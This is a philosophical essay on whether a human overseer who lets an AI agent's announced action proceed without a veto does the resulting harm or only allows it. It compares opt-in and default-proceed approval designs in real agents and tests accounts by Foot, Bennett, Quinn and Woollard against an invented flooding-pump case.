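# Doing and allowing when a human does not veto an AI's proposal

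## What does it mean to let an AI's proposal go ahead?

Many AI systems now take actions, such as running commands, changing files, moving money and operating machines. These systems are called AI agents. The people who deploy an agent usually keep some way to stop it, and the person who can do so is the overseer. A proposal is a specific action that the agent announces to the overseer before carrying it out. She can approve the proposal, veto it, or stay silent. She may be silent because she thought it over and decided not to answer, because she meant to answer and forgot, or because she never saw the message.

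Someone has to decide in advance what happens to a proposal if the overseer doesn't respond, and there are two main options. In an opt-in design, the action goes ahead only if she approves it, while in a default-proceed design, it goes ahead unless she vetoes it in time. The veto window is the time she has between when the action is announced and when it is carried out.

Under both designs, the action goes ahead if the overseer approves it and is blocked if she vetoes it. The designs differ only in what happens when she stays silent. An attentive overseer can therefore get either result under either design, and the design determines which result requires her to act. If she is asleep, busy or out of the room, the design determines whether the action happens.

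Suppose an overseer does not veto an AI's proposal, the action goes ahead, and it harms someone. Did she do the harm or only allow it, and was the decision hers at all? Philosophers have argued for decades about the difference between doing and allowing, mostly by discussing people who kill and people who fail to save. An overseer who lets an AI carry out its announced plan does not obviously fit either case.

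### The two designs on the scale of automation

Engineers distinguished opt-in from default-proceed designs long before there were AI agents. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated underwater machines, laid out ten levels of automation, from level 1, where the human does everything, to level 10, where the computer decides and acts without consulting anyone. In the wording now in common use, a computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves (opt-in), and a computer at level 6 allows the human a limited time to veto before it acts (default-proceed). At level 7 the computer acts first and informs the human afterwards. If the veto window is cut from an hour to one second, the system is still formally at level 6, but in practice the overseer can only learn of the action afterwards, as at level 7.

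In aviation, level 5 is known as "management by consent": the automation does nothing until the pilot agrees. Level 6 is "management by exception", where the automation acts unless the pilot steps in, though the term often also covers a pilot interrupting something already under way. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of a design standard of the US aviation authority, defines automation as a device independently performing a function that a human used to perform. By that definition, the difference between the two levels is quite small. At level 5 the machine has taken over choosing the action, but a human still has to release it. At level 6 the machine also releases it whenever the human is silent.

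Shneiderman (2020) objects that the ten levels run from human control to computer autonomy, as if more of one had to mean less of the other. He proposes measuring the two separately, so that a system can score high on both. The objection has some force here, because an overseer at level 6 with a day's notice, a clear description and a working veto button may have more control than an overseer at level 5 who faces a hundred requests an hour. The level alone is therefore poor evidence of how much control a person had, though it does determine what happens if she stays silent.

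### What happens now when nobody answers

Both designs are in everyday use, most visibly in coding agents. Cognition's Devin is default-proceed in its standard setting. According to Cognition's *Interactive Planning*, as it stood in July 2026, Devin draws up a plan, waits thirty seconds for feedback and then starts work. The user can change the wait or click "Wait for my approval", which makes the design opt-in. Cognition had announced with an earlier version, Devin 2.1, that the agent would wait for approval when it was unsure of its plan and otherwise proceed, and that the automatic go-ahead setting would disappear. Under such a rule, the user's silence stops some proposals and lets others proceed, depending on the agent's estimate of its own confidence.

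Jules, a coding agent from Google, treats absence in the same way. Its user can click to approve a plan, but Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* explains that if she navigates away, Jules will eventually "auto-approve the plan" on a timer, so there is "no need to babysit". The wording is odd, because no human has approved anything and the agent enters the approval itself. Since January 2026 a second agent has criticised every plan that goes forward without human intervention, and Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) credits it with a 9.5% reduction in task failures. That is the maker's own figure, and it measures whether tasks succeed, not whether the user would have objected.

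OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, does the opposite once its user has switched approvals on. A request to run a command expires after thirty minutes by default, and OpenClaw treats an expired request as a denial. A separate setting covers the case in which no device can receive the request, so the result can differ between an overseer who did not answer and one who could not be reached. But OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, in a copy of April 2026, gives "off" as the default for approval prompts on the host machine, and with prompts off the agent runs its commands without asking.

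Designers of frameworks for companies also have to decide what happens when no human responds. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a scheme for governing agents inside organisations, makes sensitive actions wait for a human. Examples include permanently blocking a bank account and restarting a safety-critical industrial process. Approval lets the action continue, rejection ends it, and a time-out leads to "Terminate or Hold", as the organisation chooses. Unlike a terminated proposal, a held one can still go ahead if approval comes late. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, lists three responses to a time-out: send the notice again, abort, or proceed with a safe default. The safe default need not be the action the agent proposed, so silence can also lead to a different, milder action.

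Opt-in is the more common arrangement, at least for actions that someone has marked as sensitive. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent systems in production as of April 2026 and found that 15 let users approve or reject individual operations as they come up, which they describe as gating each sensitive action on explicit consent. They say that one request to rework a login module can set off dozens of prompts, turning users into "OK-button machines". Avoiding this burden is the main attraction of treating silence as permission, though whether overseers then catch more or fewer errors is a question for experiments. Sixteen of the 21 systems also let users set boundaries beforehand, within which the agent acts without asking. Within those boundaries the agent makes no proposal, so the question of what a user's silence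 means does not arise.

Official guidance leans towards opt-in for the actions that matter most. In a report on agents that accompanies the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) compared the approval systems of OpenAI, Amazon and LangChain, a maker of tools for building agents. They found a shared principle that an agent must be able to pause before a consequential action and should resume only on an "explicit, recorded decision". Devin's thirty seconds would not meet that requirement, though it applies to consequential actions, and a programmer can usually still discard a plan for code. LangChain's users can also edit a proposed action instead of simply approving or rejecting it, which is perhaps best understood as vetoing the old proposal and approving a new one.

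### The pump case

Code is a poor test of moral intuitions, so from here on the example is a made-up case about flooding. Ana is the duty engineer at a company whose stores are in danger of flooding, and an AI system runs the site's pumps. At 16:30 the system tells her that at 17:00 it will start a pump that will save the stores but, by moving the water elsewhere, flood a neighbour's workshop. Ana has those thirty minutes to veto the plan, the same length of time after which an unanswered OpenClaw request lapses. The case has five versions.

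| Case | Design | The AI proposes to | Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Opt-in | start the pump | reads the message and approves |
| B1 | Default-proceed | start the pump | reads it, wants the pumping, stays silent |
| B2 | Default-proceed | start the pump | reads it, would be glad if someone else stopped it, stays silent |
| B3 | Default-proceed | start the pump | never sees the message |
| C | Default-proceed | leave a floodgate open while a river rises towards the workshop | reads it, stays silent |

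In A and in all three versions of B, the workshop floods at the same hour, from the same pump, and Ana had a working way to prevent it. A and B1 are the closest pair, since in both she knows what is coming and is content with it. But even they differ by more than a tap on a screen. In A the workshop would have stayed dry if she had put her phone away and thought no more about it, whereas in B1 it floods when she does that.

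B2 changes only her attitude. Perhaps a veto would leave her to explain the ruined stores to her manager, and she hopes a colleague will take that on. In B3 she can still stop the pump but doesn't know there is anything to stop, so her silence expresses nothing.

In the other cases, the AI sends water into the workshop that would otherwise have stayed out. In C, the river is coming anyway, the gate could hold it back, and the AI announces that it will leave the gate alone. It is a stretch to call that an action, but it is still a plan, and Ana can overrule it. If she does not, she has failed to stop the AI from letting the workshop flood.

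### Omission is one thing, allowing another

Even if Ana did nothing in the B cases, it doesn't follow that she only allowed the flood, because the distinction between acting and not acting is different from the one between doing and allowing harm.

The distinction between commission and omission is whether someone performs an act. The distinction between doing and allowing is whether someone brings an outcome about or doesn't prevent it when they could have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* uses two examples to separate these distinctions. The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined an actor who spoils a performance by failing to turn up. He performs no act, yet it is natural to say that he ruined the show and strange to say that he merely let it go badly. Jonathan Bennett supplied the reverse case, in which a donor rings her attorney to cancel a direct debit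 and a child whom the money would have fed starves. The donor performs an act, but she seems to let the child die. Philosophers dispute both readings, but if either is right, knowing whether someone acted is not enough to know whether they did the harm or allowed it.

Ana's approval in A is a commission, and her failure to veto in B1, B2, B3 and C is an omission. In every case, it remains open whether she does or allows what follows. Her silence in B1 might be like the actor's absence. Her approval in A might even be like the donor's phone call, a positive act that only clears the way for something else. The answer depends on where the line between doing and allowing lies, and there are several accounts of that.

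B3 raises a doubt about whether Ana's case falls under either doing or allowing harm. On the encyclopedia's account, an agent who does harm and an agent who allows it could both have prevented it. Ana had the means to prevent it but no reason to think of using them. Whether she could have prevented it depends on how much knowledge "could have" requires.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists four features that people easily mistake for the difference between doing and allowing, and the pump case has all of them. One is intention. A driver who runs someone over without noticing has still killed that person, and a man who watches a child drown in order to inherit has still let the child die. So Ana's wish for the pumping in B1 and her reluctance in B2 do not settle whether her silence is a doing or an allowing.

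The ease of stopping something also doesn't determine whether a person did it or allowed it. Someone who doesn't throw a life preserver still lets a person drown, even though throwing it takes no effort. Ana could have stopped the pump with one tap, which may well affect how much we blame her, but not whether she did or allowed what happened.

How certain a harm was is no better a guide to whether someone did it or allowed it. A poisoner whose victim dies has killed him even if the doses had a 20% chance of failing. The only person able to water a plant makes its death certain by not watering it, but she still allows the death rather than causing it. Likewise, if only Ana holds a veto, her silence makes the flood almost certain, but she may still have only allowed it.

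The last is the moral verdict itself. Parents who do not feed their children behave appallingly, although they let them die rather than kill them, and most people accept some killings in self-defence. So "she only allowed it" does not show that she did nothing wrong. Nor can "less bad" be part of what "allowed" means, because then nobody could ask whether allowing harm is less bad than doing it. Philosophers disagree about this question. Consequentialists, who judge conduct by its results, think that it is not, and nearly all their opponents think that it is.

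Responsibility and authorship are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. Being responsible for an outcome can mean being open to blame or praise for it, or being obliged to answer for it. The head of a department, for example, may have to answer for a mistake that no one would blame her for. Being the author of a decision means that the decision was one's own. A programmer who goes to lunch while Jules approves its own plan may well have to answer for the code she finds when she gets back, but she might still be puzzled if a colleague asked why she had decided to write it that way.

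## Is silence a way of doing harm or of allowing it?

We would naturally say that Ana flooded the workshop in case A, where she approved the pumping, and that she let it flood in B1, where she wanted the pumping and kept quiet. The choice of words matters if doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, a view that philosophers call the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing. Fiona Woollard's *The New Trolley Problem* (2023) illustrates it with Bob, who will die of a snakebite unless he gets to hospital quickly. In one version, a boulder blocks the road, and Bob can get past only by pushing it down a slope onto Victor, who can't get out of the way. In another, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, and Bob could stop it by driving into its path, but then he would reach the hospital too late. Woollard thinks that Bob may drive on past the rolling boulder but may not push the stationary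 one. If Ana's silence is like pushing the boulder, she needs a much better reason for it than if it is like driving on.

Philosophers have explained the difference between doing and allowing in many ways. The five accounts below all lead to the expected answer about Bob but to different answers about Ana.

### If Ana had been asleep

In 1977 Alan Donagan proposed asking what would have happened if the person had not intervened in the course of nature. It isn't obvious what this means, but on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, we imagine her asleep, in a trance or otherwise unable to exercise her agency. She allowed the harm if it would have happened anyway, and did it otherwise.

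This absence test is easy to apply to the pump case because the two designs differ in exactly what happens when the overseer is asleep. If Ana had been asleep in A, nobody would have answered the request and the workshop would have stayed dry, so she did the harm. In B1, the veto window would have closed at 17:00 and the pump would have started without her, so she allowed the harm. The same goes for B2 and B3, since the test doesn't depend on what she wanted or knew. In C, the river would have come through the open gate while she slept, so she allowed that flood too.

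In the absence test, we suppose the person is asleep rather than nonexistent, because removing the person entirely can give the wrong answer. Shelly Kagan described a king's younger son who squanders his inheritance and begs his elder brother, the new king, for food. The king refuses and the brother starves. If the king had never existed, the younger brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well, so a test that removes the king makes him a killer, though he clearly only let his brother die. The absence test gives the right answer, because the brother would still have starved if the king had been asleep. If we removed Ana, we would also need to know whom the company would have hired in her place.

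The absence test fails when someone else would otherwise have done the same thing. Frances Howard-Snyder imagined an SS officer, Franz, who tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed home, his colleague Hans would have tortured the prisoner to death in the same way at the same time. The absence test implies that Franz merely allowed the death, which is absurd.

Ordinary approval software can produce cases with this structure. Suppose that under the default-proceed design Ana opens the message at 16:31 and taps "approve", and the pump starts at once. If she had been asleep, it would have started at 17:00 and flooded the workshop anyway. So by the absence test she allowed the flood, although she gave the order that started the pump and the same tap in case A was a doing. An opt-in design can have the same effect if unanswered requests pass to a colleague who approves everything. Ana's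 approval would then count as allowing the flood because of a colleague she may never have heard of.

### Most of the things she could have done

In *Morality and Consequences*, Bennett distinguished harm that happens "because he did" something from harm that happens "because he didn't". In his developed account, we look for the least informative fact about a person's conduct that completes a causal explanation of the harm. If a man jogs while a swimmer drowns, the fact that he jogged helps to explain the drowning, but so does the less informative fact that he did not pull the swimmer out. Because that fact is negative, on this account he allowed the death.

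In practice, this means that a person allowed a harm if most of the ways she could have behaved at the time would have led to it, and otherwise she did it. Someone who pours salt on a slug kills it, since most of the other things he could have done would have left it alive. Someone who doesn't move a slug out of the path of a car lets it die, since few of the other things he could have done would have saved it.

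Ana could have spent the half-hour before 17:00 in many ways, such as making tea, walking round the site or writing emails. Under the opt-in design in A, nearly all of these leave the workshop dry, because hardly any include tapping "approve", so she did the harm. Under the default-proceed design, nearly all of them end in a flood, because hardly any include tapping "veto", so she allowed the harm in B1, B2, B3 and C.

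Warren Quinn attacked Bennett's count with two cases about a man called Henry. In the first, if Henry stays still, falling dust will complete an electrical circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. Any movement would prevent it. By Bennett's count Henry kills Bill by staying still, though he seems only to let Bill die. In the second, any movement by Henry will trigger a motion detector and set off the explosion. Nearly everything Henry could do would kill Bill, so if he waves an arm, by Bennett's count he merely allows the death, even though he seems to kill Bill.

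Bennett replied that stillness sometimes is a way of doing harm, as when a man finds himself sitting on a woman's chest and suffocates her by not moving. He also argued that people's intuitions about Henry are unreliable because people rarely meet situations where keeping still is almost the only way to bring something about, since these take work to arrange. They therefore assume that anyone who keeps still is allowing rather than doing.

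That second reply is weaker for software because such arrangements are easy to build. A developer could make the pump system treat any movement of Ana's phone as a veto, so that the workshop floods only if she leaves the phone alone. Or he could make every touch of the screen count as approval, including the touch that closes the message. Bennett's count seems to give the wrong answer in both cases, since it implies that Ana would do the harm by ignoring her phone under the first rule and would merely allow it by deliberately pressing "approve" under the second.

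Bennett's count also has trouble with stand-ins, as the absence test did with Franz. In another of Howard-Snyder's cases, an assassin called Sassan is about to shoot a man while a second assassin, Baxter, watches from across the street, ready to fire if Sassan hesitates. It occurs to Sassan that he could shoot Baxter instead, but he dismisses the thought and kills his target. Most of what Sassan could have done would have ended with Baxter killing the target, so by Bennett's count Sassan merely let the man die, even though he shot him.

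Bennett answered that the harm to be explained is the man's death at that particular moment. If Sassan had not fired, the man would have died a little later, so Sassan did bring about his death at that moment. The same answer works for Ana's approval at 16:31, which brought the flood forward by almost half an hour. But Howard-Snyder adjusted the story so that Baxter's bullet would otherwise have killed the man at the same moment. Similarly, if a pump system always waits until 17:00, whether or not the overseer has approved, Ana's approval makes no difference to the timing and Bennett's answer no longer helps.

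In her survey *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Woollard traces these failures to a mistake she calls the difference assumption, the idea that when someone does or allows harm, her behaviour must make the difference to whether the harm occurs. But Sassan would have killed his target even if nothing could have stopped Baxter. She suggests applying the tests to the fact about the person's behaviour instead of the harm. If Ana had not existed, it would not be true that she tapped "approve", so approving is an action under either design. It would still be true that she did not veto, so silence is an inaction. With this repair, a default can no longer turn an approval into an allowing. But Woollard thinks the repaired tests capture the difference between action and inaction, which the cases of the absent actor and the cancelled direct debit suggest is not the same as the difference between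 doing and allowing.

### Foot's sequences

Philippa Foot, whose 1967 article began the modern debate, distinguished four ways a person can be related to the sequence of events that leads to a harm. She does the harm if she *initiates* the sequence or *sustains* it when it would otherwise have ended. She allows the harm if she *enables* the sequence by removing an obstacle that would have stopped it, or *forbears to prevent* it by not stopping it when she could. Enabling counts as allowing even though it requires her to act.

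Ana forbears to prevent the flood in B1 and B2, where the system has announced its plan and will carry it out unless she stops it. In C she forbears to prevent the AI from leaving the gate open, and leaving it open is itself forbearing to prevent. B3 presumably belongs here too, though it sounds strange to say that someone forbore to stop a plan she had never heard of. Franz and Sassan cause no difficulty, since Foot's question is about the sequence that actually happened. When Ana approves at 16:31 under the default-proceed design, she starts the pumping, whatever would have happened at 17:00.

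In Case A, Ana did not merely allow the flood, but it is hard to explain why. The AI had already chosen to pump and was ready to start, so her approval seems only to have removed an obstacle, which would make it a way of allowing. Jonathan Schaffer observed that in many guns, pulling the trigger fires the bullet by removing a barrier, and no one concludes that people who shoot others merely allow them to die. Samuel Rickless, who defends Foot's view that removing a barrier is a way of allowing, makes an exception for a hangman who opens the trapdoor, because no threatening sequence existed until he pulled the lever. Likewise, no water was heading for the workshop until Ana approved. Under the opt-in design, an unanswered request would also have lapsed, so by approving the plan she arguably sustained a sequence that would otherwise have ended.

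Jeff McMahan's account of barriers leads to the same verdict. A firefighter sets up a free-standing net under a man who has jumped from a burning building. If the man's enemy takes the net away, the enemy kills him. If the firefighter moves it to catch two other people, the firefighter lets him die. McMahan concludes that removing a barrier counts as allowing harm only if the person who removes it also provided it, and it either needs her continued effort or is not yet working. The approval requirement in A was already holding back the pump without anyone's effort, so Ana did the harm by lifting it, whoever put it there.

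Woollard thinks Foot's account is the most promising but leaves out something essential. Quinn described a man who always refuels his elderly neighbour's furnace, until one day he rushes off to save some friends and the neighbour dies of cold. He let her die, although she was in no obvious danger before he left, so a person can allow harm even if the harmful sequence didn't exist before their behaviour. Woollard proposes that the sequence has to be "appropriately independent" of the person. That cannot mean causally independent, since the harm normally depends in some way on the person's behaviour whether they do it or allow it. Foot did not explain what else it could mean.

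This gap matters for Ana, the duty engineer. A river is clearly independent of her, but it is much less clear whether a plan made by her employer's system under her supervision is independent of her, especially if she switched the system on.

### The passenger on the train

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989), Quinn defended the view that harmful action is harder to justify than harmful inaction. He held that a person does harm if her most direct contribution to it is an action, and allows it if that contribution is an inaction. A contribution is less direct than another if it explains the harm only by explaining the other. If a rescue worker drives past an injured man on the way to save two others, her driving explains his death only because it explains why she didn't help him. Her most direct contribution is not helping, so she lets him die.

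The contribution can also be the action of an object. Quinn imagined a passenger on a train who is on his way to save five people. He sees someone on the track and could stop the train by pulling a cord, but then he would arrive too late to save the five. Quinn thought that if the passenger leaves the cord alone for this reason, he kills the person on the track, because the train is under his control and he wants it to go on. In Quinn's words, "by deliberately not stopping it, you do have it continue". If he has some other reason for not pulling the cord, and wouldn't mind if another passenger pulled it, he merely lets the person die.

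Cases B1 and B2 differ in this way. In B1 Ana has control of the pump through her veto and wants it to run, so the pump acts for her and she floods the workshop, even though she has no wish to see it flooded. Similarly, the passenger doesn't want to crush anyone, but he wants the train to make the movement that crushes someone. In B2 Ana stays silent to avoid an awkward conversation with her manager and would be glad if a colleague vetoed the plan, so she only allows the flood. In B3 she also allows it, because she isn't deliberately letting anything run. In A her own action makes it a case of doing harm. In C she allows the flood, at least if she has no wish for the river to come in.

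Of the five accounts, only Quinn's gives different verdicts on two overseers who know the same things and behave in the same way. This seems partly right, because in B1 Ana is using the system to get what she wants and would have been disappointed if someone had vetoed the pumping at 16:55, whereas in B2 she would have been relieved. But the log would be identical in both cases, showing a message, the time she opened it and no reply. Anyone investigating the flood would have to ask Ana what she had hoped for, and even in B1 she would have good reason to give the B2 answer.

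Woollard agrees with Quinn that people can do harm through objects without moving, but she disputes the role he gives to control and intention. In her example, someone sees a log rolling towards his enemy and could stop it with a large stone, but does nothing because he wants it to hit the enemy. He has a kind of control and the intention, yet he only allows the harm. This resembles a version of case C in which Ana welcomes the river. Quinn could reply that a passenger's control over his train is more than the ability to get in its way, and Ana's veto is closer to the cord than to the stone.

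Woollard's other example is harder to answer. A car skids towards a pedestrian, and the driver is too distracted or frightened to swerve. He does not intend the car to carry on, but he still runs the pedestrian over. Woollard says this is because people identify the driver so closely with the car that they treat it as an extension of his body. If Ana is related to the pump system as a driver is to a car, she floods the workshop in B1 and B2, and perhaps even in B3. If she is more like the man watching the log, she merely allows the flood in all three. Either way, her wishes make no difference. People understand how drivers are related to ordinary cars, but Woollard argues that they have no settled understanding yet of how people are related to driverless ones, and that the answer may depend partly on conventions they have yet to adopt.

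### When people expect a veto

Woollard starts from Foot's sequences and adds a rule about which facts can be part of one. A person does harm when an unbroken chain of substantial facts leads from her behaviour to the harm. If a non-substantial fact breaks the chain, her behaviour is only a condition of the harm, and she allows it. Positive facts, such as that a boulder rolled downhill, are substantial, while negative facts, such as that no car stood in its way, usually are not. But a negative fact is substantial if it is contrary to something that goes without saying.

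Woollard's account explains the case of the actor who fails to turn up, as Blair (2015) points out in his review of her book, *Doing and Allowing Harm*. The actor's absence is a negative fact, but it is surprising, and it leads to a positive fact, the cancelled performance. The chain is unbroken, so he did the harm.

In A, Ana taps the button, the system starts the pump and the water floods the workshop, all of which are positive facts. But if her approval works by clearing a hold in the software instead of sending a start command, the chain also includes the negative fact that nothing is holding the pump back. Woollard thinks that someone who rolls a rock out of the path of a runaway car merely allows the crash, because his action contributes to it only through the rock's absence. It would be odd, though, if whether Ana does or merely allows the harm depended on how a programmer had written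 the approval function.

Woollard's account avoids this odd result in some cases. She treats the absence of a barrier as part of the sequence if the barrier belonged to the victim, if its owner had authorised it to protect him, or if he had a claim to it that wasn't based on need. So if the company requires approval in order to protect its neighbours, Ana does the harm by clearing the hold. If it requires approval only to protect its own equipment, the odd result remains.

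On Woollard's account, the answer in the B cases depends on whether Ana's failure to veto is contrary to what people take for granted. Suppose two companies have the same pump system. At the first, duty engineers hardly ever look at the proposals, and nobody outside knows that a veto exists. If Ana works there, she merely allowed the workshop to flood. At the second, the duty engineer has standing orders to veto any pumping that would send water onto a neighbour's land, engineers have always done so, and the neighbours rely on it. If Ana works there, her silence is like the actor's absence, and she flooded the workshop. Her wishes don't matter, so B1 and B2 get the same answer. B3 may well get it too, since an actor who oversleeps spoils the show just as one who stays away on purpose does.

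C works the same way. If the company has always shut the gate when the river rises, it is surprising for the gate to stay open and for an engineer to let the AI leave it open. If no one has ever shut it, Ana merely allows the river in.

Whether a missing veto is normal depends on how we describe it. Overseers let most proposals through because most are harmless, so a missing veto is common. But a missing veto on a proposal to flood a neighbour may be unheard of. We have to choose between these descriptions before the account can give an answer.

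Blair's main objection is that bad habits can change what is normal. Woollard discusses a woman who, fed up with car thieves, removes the brake cable from her own car. A thief takes the car, can't brake and dies, and intuitively she did the harm. Blair then supposes that thefts and missing brake cables are both common in the area and that the thieves know the risk. The missing cable is no longer a surprise, so on Woollard's account she merely allowed the death. The same would apply to Ana if the engineers at the careful company gradually stopped reading their messages. Once everyone knew that, her silence would no longer be a surprise, so it would count as allowing harm rather than doing it.

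One could reply that what matters is what people are entitled to expect, whatever usually happens. The neighbours are entitled to a check even if nobody carries it out. But then we have to know what Ana's duties were before we can decide whether she did the harm, and the doctrine was meant to help settle what her duties were. This circularity may not be vicious, because standing orders can establish that people are entitled to expect a veto without settling whether the flooding was justified.

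Blair also argues that the account has trouble with stand-ins. As he reads Woollard, a fact about someone's behaviour is relevant to a harm only if some intermediate fact in the sequence depends on it. He imagines a device that would have fired his gun at the same moment if he hadn't, so that the bullet would have left the barrel anyway. Woollard replies that a closer look will always reveal some dependent step, such as pressure on the trigger, and Blair answers that a stand-in can be as detailed as the sequence it copies. Software could act as a stand-in by entering an approval on the overseer's behalf when time runs out, much as Jules does, and from then on the sequence would be the same as if she had tapped the button.

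### Can a setting turn a doing into an allowing?

On the absence test and on Bennett's count, changing the default can change whether a user does harm or allows it. Suppose the company switches the pump system from opt-in to default-proceed on Monday night. On Monday, Ana reads a proposal she likes, approves it and floods the workshop. On Tuesday, she reads the same proposal, likes it just as much and says nothing, so she merely allows the flood. Cognition announced a rule for Devin under which the agent waits for approval only if it is unsure of its plan. Under that rule, whether the user did harm or allowed it would depend on the agent's confidence.

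One reason to think this discredits the two tests is that it makes doing harm too easy to avoid. By changing a setting, a manager could ensure that his engineers never did harm through the pump system. By the absence test, he wouldn't have done the harm either. If he had been asleep and left the setting alone, Ana would have approved the pumping, because she wanted it, and the workshop would have flooded anyway. So the test implies that he and Ana both merely allowed the flood, even though together they made sure the pump would run and were content that it should. If Ana would have withheld approval under the old setting, the test counts the manager as doing the harm, which seems reasonable. It goes wrong when both of them want the pump to run.

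The two tests also give strange results for vetoes. McMahan described someone who learns that, through a misunderstanding, his accountant is about to give away a tenth of his income to save the lives of people in a poor village. He phones to stop the payment. He seems only to let the villagers die, but both tests count him as killing them, because the money would have reached them if he had been asleep or had done most of the other things he could have done. Similarly, if Ana vetoes the pumping under the default-proceed design, she does the harm to the stores, while under the opt-in design she could have allowed the same harm by ignoring the message. So if doing harm takes more justification than allowing it, the extra justification is needed for departing from whichever default the company has chosen. On Foot's and McMahan's accounts, Ana's veto withdraws help that the company was about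 to give its own stores, so she only allows the harm.

A defender of the tests can say that a default is a fact about the world and that the interface changes more than how a choice looks. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they described the options in terms of lives saved, 72% chose to save 200 people for certain over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they described the same options in terms of deaths, only 22% chose the certain option. The outcomes were identical, so the wording caused the change in preferences. Some philosophers have concluded that intuitions about doing and allowing are equally unreliable.

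Frances Kamm replied that wording doesn't affect the correct use of the distinction, because the baseline is what would happen if the person didn't intervene, except where the harm has more than one sufficient cause. Changing the pump system's default changes that baseline. Camilla Colombo objected that Kamm's reply presupposes a particular account of doing and allowing, and Kamm's baseline is very close to the absence test. So Kamm's reply shows that changing a default is more than a change of wording, but it can't also show that the absence test is correct.

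Only the opt-in design keeps the neighbour's workshop safe while the duty engineer sleeps. That is a good reason to care which default the company chooses, but it concerns the neighbour's protection before Ana has decided anything. It doesn't follow that Ana, who was awake and wanted the pumping, is related to the flood differently on Tuesday. Bennett attached no moral weight to the distinction he drew, and held that killing is no worse than letting die if both are equally easy to avoid.

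The setting determines whether Ana has to act for the workshop to flood, and on the absence test and Bennett's count that alone settles whether she does harm or allows it. Monday and Tuesday also differ on Foot's account, because Ana starts the sequence on Monday and fails to stop it on Tuesday. On Quinn's account the setting makes no difference if the overseer wants the action to go ahead, but it does matter if she is reluctant, because she then does harm by approving and allows it by staying silent. On Woollard's account a change of setting takes time to affect the verdict, because the neighbours may not know about the switch and may still be counting on the duty engineer on Tuesday.

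The verdicts are easiest to compare in a table, which includes the approval at 16:31 under the default-proceed design.

| Case | Absence test | Bennett | Foot | Quinn | Woollard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: approves, opt-in | does | does | does | does | does, in most versions |
| Approves at 16:31, default-proceed | allows | allows, unless the timing counts | does | does | does, in most versions |
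| B1: silent, wants the pumping | allows | allows | allows | does | allows, unless people expect a veto |
| B2: silent, would welcome someone else's veto | allows | allows | allows | allows | allows, unless people expect a veto |
| B3: never sees the message | allows | allows | allows | allows | allows, unless people expect a veto |
| C: silent about the open gate | allows | allows | allows | allows, unless she wants the river in | allows, unless people expect the gate to be shut |

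## Does it matter that the AI acts on the overseer's behalf?

Whether Ana floods the workshop or only allows it to flood may depend on how independent the AI's plan is of her. She didn't buy the pump system or switch it on, but her job connects her to it. Imagining two other people in her place helps clarify the question.

Ruth runs a small firm. She bought the pump system herself, told it to protect her stores and switched it on in the spring. Leo is a courier waiting for a signature in the pump room, within reach of the screen and the stop button. In each version, only one person, Ruth, Ana or Leo, reads at 16:30 that the pump will flood the neighbour's workshop at 17:00. That person thinks the stores matter more and does nothing.

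All three allow the flood by the absence test, since it would have happened even if they had been asleep. On Foot's account, all three forbear to prevent it. But few people would say that Ruth and Leo are in the same position, because Ruth started what is about to cause the damage and Leo only happens to be standing next to it.

### Letting oneself do harm

The philosopher Ingmar Persson imagined someone with her finger on the trigger of a gun who feels a spasm coming on in that finger. If she doesn't suppress the spasm, the gun will kill a man called Vic. She could suppress it, but doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that she lets herself kill Vic, without intending to. In an earlier statement of the case, Persson (2002) considered the objection that the finger fires the gun and she doesn't act at all. Ruth might say something similar about her pump.

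Persson used the case against the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing. Suppose that you may let Vic be killed but may not kill him. If you don't suppress the spasm, you let him be killed, which you may do, but you also let yourself kill him, which is surely wrong if killing him is wrong. So the same omission seems to be both permitted and forbidden. Woollard, reviewing the book in which Persson develops the argument, replies that defenders of the doctrine only claim that *merely* allowing harm is easier to justify, and most of them don't count letting oneself kill as merely allowing. Persson anticipated this reply and asks why it should matter whether a twitch begins inside or outside someone's body when nobody chose it in either case.

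Jason Hanna's example involves a past action instead of a spasm. One morning a woman puts poison in a teapot that a man drinks from every afternoon. She can still warn him. If she says nothing, her silence allows what she did that morning to become a killing, but is not itself a killing.

Hanna tested how bad the woman's silence is by varying what else is at stake. Suppose she has time either to warn the man or to save five strangers from drowning. If failing to warn him were merely allowing harm, she ought to save the five, because someone who can prevent only one of two such harms should normally prevent the larger. But it seems that she must warn him, so her silence would be worse than merely allowing his death. Now suppose that five people are about to drink the tea, and she can reach them in time only by driving over someone lying unconscious on a narrow path. If failing to warn them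 were as bad as killing them, she ought to drive on, because she would be choosing between killing five people and killing one. But it seems that she must not drive on, so her silence isn't as bad as killing.

The first result carries over to Ruth quite well. If she can either veto the pumping or stop a burst main from flooding five other workshops, her neighbour can reasonably expect her to deal with her own pump first. Leo should probably go to the burst main. The second result is weaker when only property is at stake. If Ruth had to drive through a stranger's greenhouse to save two workshops from her pump, some people would say she should do it and pay for the glass.

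According to Unruh's *Letting Climate Change*, Hanna's case is one of the simplest of many in which someone contributes to a harm through more than one piece of behaviour. For example, a government funds coal-fired power stations and fifty years later passes up a chance to prevent the damage. With Ruth's system, the same pattern takes only a few months and ends with a half-hour in which she learns exactly what harm is coming.

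Another of Hanna's cases is even closer to the pump. Someone who has started a threat to five people presses a button that will save them but kill someone else. She can still press a second button that cancels both effects. Ruth's veto works like the second button, since it would keep the workshop dry and leave the stores to flood. Hanna thinks defenders of the doctrine would have to tell her to press it, because it would be odd to forbid her to start something and then permit her to let it run when she could easily stop it. Unruh is less sure, because the five are now out of danger and pressing the second button would put them back in it. Hanna's answer looks right if the stores are Ruth's own, because nobody else loses by the veto, but it is harder to accept if five tenants keep their goods there and have stopped worrying about them.

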